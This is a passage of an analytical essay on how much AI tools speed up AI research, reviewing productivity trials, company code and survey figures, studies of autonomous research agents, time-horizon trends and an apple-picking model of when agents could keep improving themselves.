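What happens after full automation depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research inputs, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than AI software in general, progress still explodes but takes longer to do so. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

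We can't infer from past growth which of these to expect. Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers has usually held back technology more than a lack of ways to coordinate them. If so, the historical data come from a period when the limit didn't apply, so they contain little information about where it is.

Part of the limit comes from experiments that must happen in order. Suppose an idea takes five rounds of experiments to develop, each lasting a week and depending on the results of the one before. With enough chips, a thousand researchers would need the same five weeks as one researcher. The larger group can test many more variants in each round, but if the quality of the variants follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is only about twice as far above the average as the best of ten. Thinking faster doesn't shorten the five weeks either. Trammell notes that more compute allows more experiments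 at once, but finishing each one sooner takes a technological advance such as faster chips.

The thousand researchers could instead develop a thousand ideas at once. This works better if they have a thousand different ideas worth developing, which copies of one AI may not have. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a reader objected that human researchers bring different training and backgrounds to their work, whereas AI copies are identical. The reply was that a laboratory would have the copies work on many tasks in parallel, rather than use them to improve its accuracy on a single task.

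Both views are right about different parts of research. Suppose a thousand copies judge the same question, such as which research direction is best, and the correlation between their errors is 0.1. Averaging their answers is only about as good as averaging the answers of ten independent judges. The same correlation does much less harm if each copy is fixing a different bug. Extra copies should therefore help most with coding and running experiments, and least with decisions such as choosing a research direction, which many people already expect to be the bottleneck.

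Trammell doesn't think these limits are permanent. AI workers can share code, records and context without years of training, so switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-off gain in coordination. Developers may also learn to make AI teams more varied than human ones, although AI teams are currently much less varied.

Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and a fixed amount of time. The problem could be, for example, to make the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. The results would show at what group size extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how much larger groups could become with better coordination tools. But experiments on such a small model finish quickly, so the test would probably understate how much time a laboratory spends waiting for experiments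 on large models.

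## How much do AI tools speed up the people who build AI?

All these models need an estimate of how much AI speeds up current researchers. Published estimates range from a slowdown to a fourfold gain, partly because AI has improved quickly and partly because the studies measure different things.

### A trial that found a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. A randomised trial can separate the effect of AI from other differences between people who use it and people who don't. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor,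 a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterward, they still believed AI had cut it by 20%, so the work with AI took about one and a half times as long as that estimate implied.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. At that rate, someone who keeps asking until a suggestion is good enough needs more than two attempts on average, and has to check each one.

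The slowdown result is now out of date because the models tested are so old. About half of the developers had never used Cursor. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and none of the work was AI research. With only sixteen people, the plausible range ran from a 2% slowdown to a 39% one. The gap between measured and perceived speed still matters because most of the newer figures from AI companies are based on employees' beliefs about their own productivity.

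### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers, and published raw results in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits needed 4% less time, with a plausible range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero effect.

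METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain, because this kind of trial requires people to do some of their tasks without AI, and many no longer wanted to. Iyer notes in *Does AI speed up research?* that more participants dropped out of the second trial because they would have lost too much by working without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

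Held-back tasks can distort a trial's result a lot. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% of their time overall. If the developer holds back two-thirds of the tasks that AI helps with, the measured saving will be only 12.5%.

It also became harder to measure how long a task took. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited. If an agent runs for an hour but needs only ten minutes of a person's attention, the task took an hour if one counts the agent's running time and ten minutes if one counts the person's. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that the data were too unreliable to show by how much, and it began redesigning the experiment. Better tools will make reliable data even harder to get, since developers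 will want more money to work without them.

### Anthropic's code and its employees' estimates

Company records avoid the recruitment problem but have no control group. The most detailed are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase. The true share may be higher, because the rest includes files that other software generated. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits.

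The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it raises productivity. If engineers had to write the same program either way, an AI that wrote 90% of it without taking any human time would make coding ten times as fast. Redwood Research guessed that at a 90% share, engineers would actually be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code that is worth very little.

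Code per person is somewhat more informative. At Anthropic, it stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to about 2.5 times that level by the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says the last figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines without accounting for their quality. The company doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so they have one less reason to pad their code.

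Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model, as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's research on how people overestimate their gains. If its employees overestimated by the same proportion as the developers in METR's first trial, they actually produced about 2.7 times as much. Nobody knows whether they did, because Anthropic's researchers have far more practice with these tools than those developers had, but less recent experience of working without them.

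METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, which the company used as evidence in a February 2026 risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, how it framed its questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to questions like these.

The fourfold figure is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that overall progress had sped up by well under a factor of two. Under Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb, researchers who work four times as fast with the same chips should make progress 2.1 times as fast. Either the poll result is too high, or extra labour achieves less than the rule assumes.

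Anthropic seems to believe the second at least in part. It estimates, in a passage quoted by Redwood Research, that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observes. Redwood finds this very hard to believe and expects that a 40-fold speed-up of labour would do much more than double progress. The disagreement looks like the one about σ between labour and compute. If the two have equal weight and σ is 0.5, 40 times as much labour makes research 1.95 times as fast, which is almost exactly the doubling that Anthropic estimates. If σ is 1, it makes research 6.3 times as fast.

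### What eight times as much code implies

The growth in code can be evidence about σ between tasks. The formula for people who can move between tasks gives the uplift from a known speed-up in coding, and it also works backwards from the amount of code people end up writing.

Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, AI speeds up only coding, and researchers divide their time to get the most research done. If each researcher now writes eight times as much code, the formula gives the following.

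| σ between coding and other work | How many times faster coding must be | Share of time now spent on coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly depends on σ. When tasks are complements, people spend the time they save on other work, so they could end up writing eight times as much code only if coding became enormously faster. When tasks are substitutes, people shift their time into coding, so a modest speed-up is enough.

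The first row is a problem for the strictest weakest-link model, in which every unit of other work needs a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding would free only the half of the week that coding used to take. Researchers could then do twice as much of everything else, so they would need only twice as much code, not eight times as much. The second row is possible but looks unlikely, since it implies that Anthropic's researchers spend less than an hour and a half of a 40-hour week on coding. That row uses σ = 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

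All of this assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, which is doubtful. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without access to AI wrote more lines per task with it, probably between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many. If Anthropic's AI-written code is 1.5 times as wordy as human code, and half of what remains after correcting for that is barely useful, the real increase is 2.7-fold instead of eightfold. The uplift then falls to between 1.6 and 1.9 for σ from 0.3 to 1.

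The evidence against strong complements also mostly disappears. At σ = 0.3, a 2.7-fold increase requires coding to be only about six times as fast, with people spending 22% of their time on it, which is believable. The strictest case still fails, but not by much, since it allows a twofold increase in code.

Anthropic could narrow this down without a randomised trial by having people remove useless lines from samples of old and new code, and by recording how researchers divide their hours. If researchers spend a much smaller share of their time on coding than they did before AI, σ is probably below one.

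### Why people gain more on the tasks they choose

METR's trials measured how much faster people finish tasks they had already decided to do. Most company figures cover whatever people work on now, so they will usually be higher. In METR's example, an engineer makes far more program changes once AI speeds up that kind of work.

If a researcher spends 40 hours a week on core work and AI makes that work 1.25 times faster, it now takes 32 hours. The researcher might spend the eight hours saved on side projects, such as charts and small tools, which AI makes 20 times faster. Those projects would take 160 hours without AI, so the whole week's output would take 200. AI therefore speeds up the researcher's new mix of work fivefold, but the original core work only 1.25-fold.

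The true gain in value is at least 25%, because the researcher could have used the eight hours to do 25% more core work but preferred the side projects. It is at most fivefold, because before AI the researcher could have completed a fifth of the new list in a week but preferred the old list. If an hour of side work done by hand is worth a tenth as much as an hour of core work, the gain is 40%, much closer to the lower limit. This reasoning assumes that people choose well and that twice as much of the same mix of work is worth twice as much.

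Anthropic gives an example of this kind of work, in which Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on the job, which suggests that the fixes were worth less than that much of an engineer's time. They still had some value even though nobody would have made them by hand, so they should count as more than zero but less than four years of extra output.

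In an August 2025 survey by Anthropic, its employees estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, and that their overall productivity gain was about 50%. The March 2026 poll was about projects that people would have done regardless, which was meant to exclude new kinds of work, but people can still add extra tests and charts to those projects. A reader of Redwood Research's essay objected that neither the speed-up on current work nor the share of work done by AI measures how AI changes what a company chooses to do.

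For forecasting AI progress, the gain in value is the number that matters, and no company has published a direct measurement of it.

### A training program that runs 52 times faster

A test with a fixed goal and an automatic score avoids the problem of changing task lists. Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI, and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

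These numbers measure how fast the program runs, so they don't show that Claude is 13 times as productive as a person, or how far the person would get if given a week. The gain also depends on how inefficient the program was to begin with, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The company considers the comparison between models more informative, and that comparison shows a very large improvement within one year.

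Gains are much harder to find in code that experts have already tuned. Iyer describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that compares improving an algorithm to picking apples. An AI agent is like a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people missed, but can't reach any higher. In March 2026 agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms equal to about a week of skilled human work. Running the agent again doesn't yield another week's worth, because it has already found the improvements within its reach. A laboratory that added up the time saved in each run would therefore overestimate how much further the agents could improve the algorithm.

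Most engineering work is less clearly defined than this test. Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code completes its users' tasks without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the single setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two or three days.

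Another copy of Claude judges whether these tasks succeeded, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month, so part of the rise may not be real. A success rate of 76% also leaves a lot of work for people. If a project needs three such tasks in a row to succeed and nobody corrects the failures, it succeeds 44% of the time.

### How much of the research AI leads

The figures for code cover only part of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to cover all of it by sorting the company's model research and development into 378 task categories and weighting each by the staff time it takes. The resulting figure is closer to the automated share α than any other published figure. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of this work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*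 (Campbell, 2026).

The 26% is far below the 80% figure for code. If the 26% took no human time and AI gave no help with the rest, people who could move freely between tasks would do research 1.35 times as fast at σ = 0 and 1.8 times as fast at σ = 0.5. But AI does help with the rest. At σ = 0, the fourfold gain that employees reported in March would require people to do the other 74% about three times as fast. That is possible, but most of the gain would then have come from AI assisting people rather than taking the lead.

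Weighting by current staff time can also understate automation. Suppose AI makes half of a laboratory's original work ten times faster and σ is zero. That half now takes only 9% of people's time, so its weight falls to 9%. Under a weakest-link model, such a measure would rise slowly even while automation was advancing quickly. Weights based on how long the work would take without AI overstate automation, because they include side projects that nobody would have done by hand. The α in the formulas uses the hours people spent before AI.

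Even when AI leads a task, a person may still have to set the goal and check the result. In that case, the task isn't fully automated, and the time those steps take limits how much the laboratory gains.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes similar changes. By its own measurements, the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" by that month. This is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and their use is growing faster than other teams' at the company. They now contribute code faster, run more experiments, and give the agents harder tasks, which the agents complete more often.

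The growth in experiments is probably the most useful of these findings. People can write a lot of code that does nothing for research, but experiments use scarce computing power, so a team has some reason to run only those it expects to learn from. However, researchers might also be running more experiments because the company bought more chips or because the experiments are smaller. OpenAI doesn't claim that research as a whole has sped up as much as these measures. It warns that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, though it thinks the tools are "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

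People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide when to scale up. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a researcher would need to do more than well-defined tasks.

### Too much to read and too much to test

A weakest-link model predicts that work will pile up at the steps AI doesn't speed up. At Anthropic, it has piled up at human code review. The company responded partly by automating review, and an AI reviewer now reads every proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

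Catching a third of the bugs that human engineers missed is a gain, but it doesn't show that people can stop reviewing code. The figure covers only bugs that had already passed whatever checks were in place, so it doesn't measure how many bugs the tool misses that a person would have caught.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) finds that attention is scarce throughout the company. By August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half of their work week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools that show them what their agents are doing, which suggests that they are giving up on reading everything. Hiring managers now put more emphasis on judgement and autonomy, and less on technical knowledge.

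Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new AI tools. This is better evidence than a comparison between heavy and light users, because it rules out that heavy users were more productive to begin with. It doesn't rule out that people take up a new tool when they have work that suits it. The output measures include code, sales and contracts processed, which are easier to count than research.

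Usage records are weaker evidence of uplift. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examines 207,000 research sessions to find out which tasks scientists use Claude for, but session records can't show how long a scientist would have taken without Claude, or whether they would have done the task at all.

Anthropic also reports an explosion of new initiatives, tools and simulations, far more than it can pursue. This backlog is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it seems, because researchers with more ideas than they can test may still make faster progress by testing only the best ones. Iyer, who regards research taste as the main constraint on AI's contribution to research, would expect choosing those ideas to be the difficult part. A laboratory with a thousand untested ideas and enough chips for ten experiments gains from the extra ideas only if someone can tell which ten to test.

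## Can AI agents carry out research projects on their own?

Uplift figures measure people and AI working together, so they don't show what the people still contribute. One way to find out is to give agents a whole project to do without help and see where it goes wrong. Under a weakest-link model, the project should fail at one or two steps however good the rest of the work is, while under an average-skill model, excellent engineering should make up for some poor judgement.

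### Six days alone with a research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers for their main research questions and gave each question to an AI agent. The researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and Kapoor's team, which runs a project called CRUX, calls this a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't have seen the answers, because the papers weren't public. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions.

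Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models take on and how well developers can control them. The other was about how to detect changes in the data fed to a type of AI model that makes predictions from tables.

Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit to rent chips for experiments, and a computer with full web access. It could hand work to subagents and send drafts to AI reviewers.

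The authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. But the agents had done all the engineering, including repairing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and writing code that reproduced every result. Nine of the eleven colleagues who had predicted the outcome had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

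The agents weren't short of ideas at the start either, since their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ones. The trouble began when they had to test those hypotheses and respond to the results. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement about what is good enough to publish | The agents rejected promising hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets |
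| Uncreative responses to flaws in the research design | When AI reviewers objected, the agents added caveats and made narrower claims |
| Not backing out of dead ends | One agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper about the negative result |
| Poor awareness of time and money | Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent |
| Drifting away from instructions | Both papers ran to a tenth page, although the limit was nine |

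The experiment's AI reviewers tested whether a chain of unreliable steps can succeed if agents catch errors and try again. In about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents still didn't fix the main problems, and they treated the fatal objections as no more important than the minor ones. Each new draft was a more careful version of the same bad study, and retrying helps only if the next attempt is different. The reviewer may also be worse at judging papers than these results suggest, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well on two bad papers.

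To check whether the software around the model had caused the problems, the team repeated the tables project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The second agent improved on the first by finding a real dataset. But its experiments were again too small, it contributed nothing new, and it mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

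Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The core team discloses that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest models, because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. The results are good evidence about how two models failed in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about what the best agents could do at the time.

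The pattern fits a weakest-link model fairly well, since good engineering didn't make up for the weaknesses in either paper. It doesn't show how good the agent would need to be at its weakest skill. If an hour of a researcher's advice when the agent dropped its first hypothesis had led to a publishable paper, one person could have supervised many such projects. If the agent had then gone wrong somewhere else, people would have had to stay closely involved. The study didn't test whether such advice would have been enough, but the next one could with little extra work.

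### Failures at other steps

Projects sometimes fail at steps other than judgement. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have a team of AI agents produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish. Three failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth produced a paper that passed review at a venue where AI systems had to be the first authors. Trehan and Chopra reported these attempts in January 2026, and by that summer the CRUX agents had few problems with implementation. This is only tentative evidence that the weakest step can change within months, because the projects were different.

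*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers many more projects, with 100 research tasks, and describes 45 patterns of failure. Of these, 37 belong to a particular stage, such as planning, execution or writing. One pattern resembles what happened in the CRUX study. An agent read about a data-driven method that worked and considered it, but rejected it for its own physics-based approach and stuck with that.

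In November 2026, OpenAI measured how unevenly its agents perform in its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), which is worse than they did on research, even though coding is usually considered AI's strong point. The usual ranking of tasks, with engineering as the easiest to automate and research ideas as much harder, is probably too coarse. A laboratory could have a bottleneck in one difficult kind of programming while AI handles much of what people think of as research.

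### A project with a score

Anthropic reports a much better result from a project it calls open-ended. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The scale for measuring success ran from how well the weak supervisor did by itself to how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers.

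Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97%. If the gap ran from 60% to 80% correct answers, the humans would have reached about 65% and the agents more than 79%. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two humans, and used about $18,000 of computing power.

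The main difference from the CRUX projects is that every attempt received a score. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always tell whether one idea was better than another, and they could replace good judgement with many trials. An average-skill model predicts this substitution. In the CRUX study, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a convincing answer, and quantity didn't help because they stopped with most of their money unspent.

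A score can also mislead. Anthropic says the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may have found methods that suited the models and test they were given, or that work only at small scale. In either case, 97% overstates how much of the real problem they solved, and somebody still had to decide whether to trust the result.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a moment where the researcher took an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's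 was better.

The best model from November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, chance could easily move each figure by four points, so the improvement is probably real.

The 64% covers only moments where the human choice turned out badly, so, as Anthropic points out, it isn't a comparison between AI and human judgement. Almost any different suggestion has an advantage at such moments. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

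If researchers choose badly at a share b of all moments, the two figures imply that AI's choice is better 0.64b + 0.20(1 − b) of the time. This passes 50% only when b is above 68%. If researchers choose badly at one moment in five, AI's choice is better 29% of the time. People should therefore keep making these decisions for now, unless they go wrong far more often than seems likely.

But AI can improve research decisions without being better on average. A researcher who asks it for a second opinion, and can recognise a better idea, gains from the 64% of bad moments and the 20% of good ones. This is a reason to expect a period when AI judgement raises uplift considerably even though agents working alone still fail.

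### Tasks a week long

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can finish alone, measured by how long they take a person. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

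Forecasters who followed this trend closely still underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had guessed in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. The range was wide because the test had few long tasks. METR (2026) reports that its earlier suite contained only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. It also reports that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. The November update to the suite added much longer tasks.

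METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A horizon measured at 40 hours could be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so this error would shift a forecast by only about that long. An error that grew with task length would be worse, because it could make the doubling time wrong too. This could happen if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

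A doubling of the time horizon may not mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons came from crossing this easy range, so the recent growth is more impressive than the same number of doublings would have been earlier.

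Horizons look much shorter on company work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences in how each company defines a task and a success may explain some of this gap. Still, if horizons double every 3.6 months, a gap that large would take about 18 months to close, so a forecaster who treats benchmark horizons as horizons for real research could be well over a year too early.

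The CRUX agents completed the long, laborious parts of their projects and went wrong in a few decisions, many of them made on the first day. If they had instead failed at random, project length alone might have explained the failures, without any weak step. An agent with a 40-hour horizon that failed at random and at a steady rate would finish a three-month project about once in 8,000 tries.

### Apples within reach

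Agents can thus beat people on a scored problem and still be unable to replace them. The apple-picking model, in which agents quickly take the improvements within their reach but no others, offers an explanation. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give the share of apples still on the tree as

apples remaining = h·e^(−s_H·x_H − s_A·x_A) + (1 − h)·e^(−s_H·x_H)

Here h is the share of apples that agents can reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and on agents, and s_H and s_A are the rates at which that spending finds apples. The first term counts the low apples, which people and agents can both pick, and the second counts the high apples, which only people can pick.

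Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples. People find about a tenth of the remaining apples for each week's pay, and agents search ten times as fast for the same money.

| Spending, in weeks of a researcher's pay | Apples left by people alone | Apples left by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 82% | 65% |
| 5 | 61% | 60% |
| 10 | 37% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 60% |

The agents start much faster, but the people overtake them at about five weeks' pay. At exactly that budget, one agent would seem to be worth one person, but two agents would not be worth two people. Doubling the spending on agents still leaves 60% of the apples on the tree, because the first agent has already taken nearly everything within reach. Doubling the spending on people cuts the remainder from 61% to 37%.

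The value of an agent therefore depends on whether people or other agents worked on the problem before it. That value is also hard to estimate. Cunningham and Shetty put it at about a week of skilled work for agents in March 2026, but they also give a figure of about a month, based on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence.

The cheapest plan is to start with agents and switch to people before the agents run out of apples they can find. In the example, a laboratory should spend 1.8 weeks' pay on agents, which leaves 67% of the apples. People alone would have needed four weeks to get that far, so the laboratory saves a little over two weeks' pay. It saves this only once, because people then find a tenth of the remaining apples each week, just as they would have without the agents.

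A better model puts new discoveries within the agents' reach, and progress jumps again. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, saw a similar pattern in AI's work on Paul Erdős's problems. AI had helped solve about fifty, about six hundred remained, and Tao expected a few more to be solved after the next big advance in the models. In a real laboratory, progress would look fairly smooth, because companies release models often and each human discovery gives agents something new to improve.

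### When the agents grow taller by themselves

The process could sustain itself if the apples were improvements to AI. Cunningham and Shetty assume that people must pick some minimum number of apples before the first useful agent is possible. After that, the reach of each new generation rises in proportion to the further apples that people and agents have picked between them. Call the proportion k, and let f(h) be how densely apples grow at the top of the agents' current reach. Agents can then keep improving without human help if

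k × f(h) > 1

If raising the reach by one centimetre brings in enough apples to raise it by another 1.2 centimetres in the next generation, each gain is 20% larger than the last. If the next gain is only 0.8 centimetres, the gains shrink, and the first centimetre leads to five in total before the agents stall. In terms of time horizons, the gains grow only if each doubling improves the agents' research enough to produce more than one doubling in the next generation.

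Whether agents can keep improving themselves depends on how many improvements lie just beyond their current abilities, and nobody has counted those. A run of successes with easy improvements is weak evidence of how many harder ones there are. The number can also vary with difficulty, so agents might improve themselves for several generations, reach a level where few further improvements are within their abilities, and stop until people find a way past it.

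The apple-picking model differs from both main families of models. In a task-based model, AI makes researchers more productive, so progress stays faster for as long as they use it. In a simple average-skill model, extra copies of an AI always add more research effort. In the apple-picking model, a new AI brings a jump in progress, but its copies soon stop adding anything and human progress continues at its old rate. No number of short pickers can reach the top of the tree, so the model avoids the implication Tadepalli objects to, that enough weak researchers could replace one Alec Radford. It also differs from a weakest-link model because the low apples are worth having even if nobody picks the high ones.

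The two families of models usually describe technology with a single number, the level of software efficiency. Cunningham and Shetty need two, one for the low apples remaining and one for the high ones. This seems right to the extent that equally efficient programs can differ in how much an agent could still improve them. But their model leaves out experiment compute and AI that helps people work faster. Such help would also raise the human rate of progress, and each new AI model would bring both a jump and a lasting acceleration.

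### Were the agents' improvements shallow?

In April 2026, Cunningham and Shetty argued that agents were improving well-studied algorithms, but mostly through shallow changes. Their best example is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, using the NanoGPT program. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 successive records.

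Some human contributions were deep. Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training, came from original mathematical work and cut training time by 21%. Developers have since used it to train much larger models. The two AI contributions examined were routine by comparison. One replaced slow loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2%, and the other combined two operations on the chip and saved about 0.9%. The average record in the competition cut the time by about 4.4%, although early records were easier to set.

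However, an improvement doesn't have to be deep to be large. One of the largest human gains, at 32%, came from adopting techniques already well known elsewhere. Agents can make useful progress with changes of this kind. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a similar program over roughly two days. About 20 of them worked together to produce an 11% improvement, and Karpathy hadn't found any of them by hand. Kirgis and colleagues also list a 2026 Prime Intellect project in which agents automatically searching for better NanoGPT settings beat the human baseline.

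By the autumn, AI was producing clearly deep results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, an AI-generated proof settled how fast anyone can multiply two very large tables of numbers, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For tables with n rows and columns, it takes about n^2.25 operations. Over decades, researchers had lowered the exponent only to about 2.37, and many had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

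AI and people produced other results together. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions about which problems computers can't solve quickly. An internal Anthropic model had found the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. The exponents fell only from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995, which again shows that the size of an improvement is a poor guide to its depth. In November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about a new algorithm for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects a network, a problem that had been open for decades. The people who published it credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

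The agents' independence is partly in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if people gave the agents a good deal of direction, these results show that AI can make more than routine improvements.

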